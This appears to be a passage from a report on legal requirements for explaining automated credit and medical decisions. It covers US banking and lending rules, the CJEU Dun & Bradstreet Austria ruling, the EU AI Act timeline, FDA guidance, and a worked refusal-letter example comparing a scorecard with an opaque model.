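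On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version drops the passages on sensitivity analysis and describes testing more generally. According to *Model Risk Management*, by the consultancy KPMG, it has no prescriptive requirements for sensitivity testing, although banks should still match the rigour of their tests to the risk.

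The agencies do, however, now mention interpretability by name. They suggest that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical when a bank cannot easily evaluate the theory behind a model. They do not define these measures, which could include post-hoc explanations. Their listing it as one optional technique is weak evidence that they now value interpretability more than sensitivity analysis.

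The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative AI, so a bank that assesses loans with a language model has to determine suitable controls itself. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

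The guidance probably still applies if a bank chooses a scorecard. A scorecard's points come from a statistical method, even though adding them up is simple arithmetic, which the agencies exclude from their definition of a model. A scorecard may save the bank work, though, because the agencies accept less rigorous testing for models that are simpler or matter less to the business.

The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or method from the bank that buys it, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data. Varying the inputs shows how the model behaves but not what data the vendor trained it on, so the bank needs the vendor's help.

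### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required score is not enough.

The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if the letter does not say that the period was too short.

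In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for their decisions, even if they do not understand their own model. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm WBK reports in *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the bureau withdrew several documents on refusal notices and AI at the same time.

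The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, and neither contains an exception for complex models. A lender must therefore still give specific reasons, but has less official advice on how to extract them from an opaque model. The bureau withdrew 67 documents together, and Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* explains that it wanted to keep even lawful guidance only where that guidance was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. The withdrawal therefore does not show that the bureau now thinks the circular was wrong.

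### The Austrian credit score case

European data protection law entitles people to more than a list of the factors behind an automated decision. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her anything more. It had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this explanation was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

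The company still provided nothing more, so CK tried to have the decision enforced. The Vienna court hearing that dispute appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor; and
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

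The expert also wanted a list of other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's account. She had good reason to check it, because the information the company had given her showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a case referred by the Vienna court, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. The right exists mainly to let them give their views and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must describe the procedure and principles actually applied.

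To meet this duty, a company must enable people to understand which of their personal data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The judges also rejected the excuse that the calculation is too complicated to explain.

The judges then suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation of the credit score sufficiently clear if it told CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Varying the inputs is therefore a way to explain a result as well as to test a model. The lender can run the actual model on altered data, so it does not need a second model to imitate it.

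The judges suggested only that the Vienna court "could" accept such an explanation, and they were writing about profiling of this kind. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the company must explain how it used the data as well as which data it used. If CK were told that she would have passed at a different address, she still would not know whether her age had also counted.

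Trade secrets can limit what the applicant sees, but the company cannot decide this alone. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The judges therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender cannot necessarily avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the same court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

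### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. It sets these main duties for high-risk systems that bear on the choice of model:

| Subject | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Users can interpret the output and use it properly, with instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits |
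| Human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance, and override or stop it |
| Accuracy and robustness | The system performs at an appropriate level throughout its life and withstands errors and faults |

A developer could meet all of these requirements with an opaque model. The Act sets no minimum AUC and does not require a particular type of model. To show that a system withstands errors, a developer would need something like the perturbation tests described earlier. Under the Act, staff who oversee the system are expected to interpret its output with the available tools, which could include post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model makes that duty easier to meet, but in the apartment-price experiments, readable weights did not ensure that people noticed mistakes.

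These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

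According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed, so companies should not plan on a further extension. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using an older opaque model for years without meeting these duties, although the GDPR would still apply.

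Article 86 of the Act also gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Because the GDPR already covers fully automated refusals, Article 86 should matter most when an employee makes the decision with real input from a model.

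It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 before December 2027. The Act does not postpone the article itself, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is postponed.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on evidence of performance. Depending on the type of device, a manufacturer must show either that the device is safe and effective or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommended testing on data independent of the training data and reporting results for relevant patient groups, with measures of uncertainty.

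The FDA's approach to transparency leaves room for opaque models. In principles published in 2024 with the Canadian and British regulators, it listed a device's purpose, development and performance among the things users should know, but included the device's logic only "when available".

Readability can matter more when a manufacturer wants to avoid device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption.

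The sleep apnoea scorecard described earlier seems a plausible candidate, because a doctor can check the whole calculation on paper. The maker of an opaque model would find it much harder to meet this condition. Varying the inputs might help, but seeing how the output responds to a few changes does not necessarily show a doctor the basis for that output.

### One refused loan under these rules

In an invented example, a woman applies for a loan. She has made three late payments in two years, her debt ratio is 45%, her accounts are two years old on average, and she has held the same job for six years. The lender's scorecard approves anyone with at least 60 points.

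| Input | Her points | Average for applicants who narrowly passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Debt ratio | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Age of accounts | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Time in job | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 24 |

The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to choose the reasons by this comparison. The letter would list late payments first, then the debt ratio and the age of her accounts.

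If the lender also sends her the points table, she can work out what would have changed the decision. A clean payment record earns 25 points, which would raise her total to 58. A debt ratio below 30% also earns 25, which would raise it to 53. Neither change alone would be enough, but both together would give her 73.

She can also judge whether an error in her file matters. Suppose two of the three late payments belong to someone else. One late payment earns 15 points, so the corrected total is 48 and the lender would still refuse her. She might correct the record anyway, knowing the error did not decide this application.

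Now suppose the lender uses an opaque model instead, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 8%. It reruns the model with different facts:

| Change to her data | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Refuse |
| No late payments | 9% | Refuse |
| Debt ratio of 25% | 11% | Refuse |
| Accounts seven years old | 13% | Refuse |
| No late payments and a debt ratio of 25% | 4% | Approve |

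The lender can truthfully tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had no late payments and a debt ratio of 25%. This is the kind of explanation the European judges had in mind. To be safe, the lender should also list all the personal data the model used and describe in general terms how they affected the result.

No single change in the table leads to approval, so the lender has to test changes together to find a combination that does. Several combinations may work, and the lender has to decide which to report.

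To write an American refusal letter, the lender needs the principal reasons for the refusal. Changing one input at a time reduces the risk by 5, 3 and 1 percentage points, which suggests the same order of reasons as the scorecard. But these figures depend on the applicant's other inputs and on the values the lender tries. Lowering the debt ratio reduces the risk by 3 points if the late payments remain and by 5 if they are gone. If the lender had tried a debt ratio of 5% instead of 25%, debt might have come first.

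The scorecard's ranking also depends on the comparison the lender chooses, which could be the average for all applicants instead of the average for those who narrowly passed. But the points for one input never depend on another input. With the opaque model, the lender should fix its comparison values and method before looking at individual refusals, so that nobody can choose whichever reason looks best.

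The sensitivity analysis should also change related inputs together. An opaque model might use a dozen measures of late payment, and changing only one could have almost no effect. The lender might then leave late payments out of the letter, even though they were the main reason for the decision.

A lender that takes its reasons for refusing credit from SHAP scores, or from a refusal letter in which a language model explains its own decision, should check those reasons by changing the facts in the application and rerunning the model.

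The lender can therefore give lawful reasons when it uses the opaque model, but the applicant has to trust that it ran the right tests, because she cannot repeat them herself as she could the scorecard's calculation. If she contests the refusal a year later, the lender will need the exact version of the model it used, because the same tests on a retrained model might produce different reasons.
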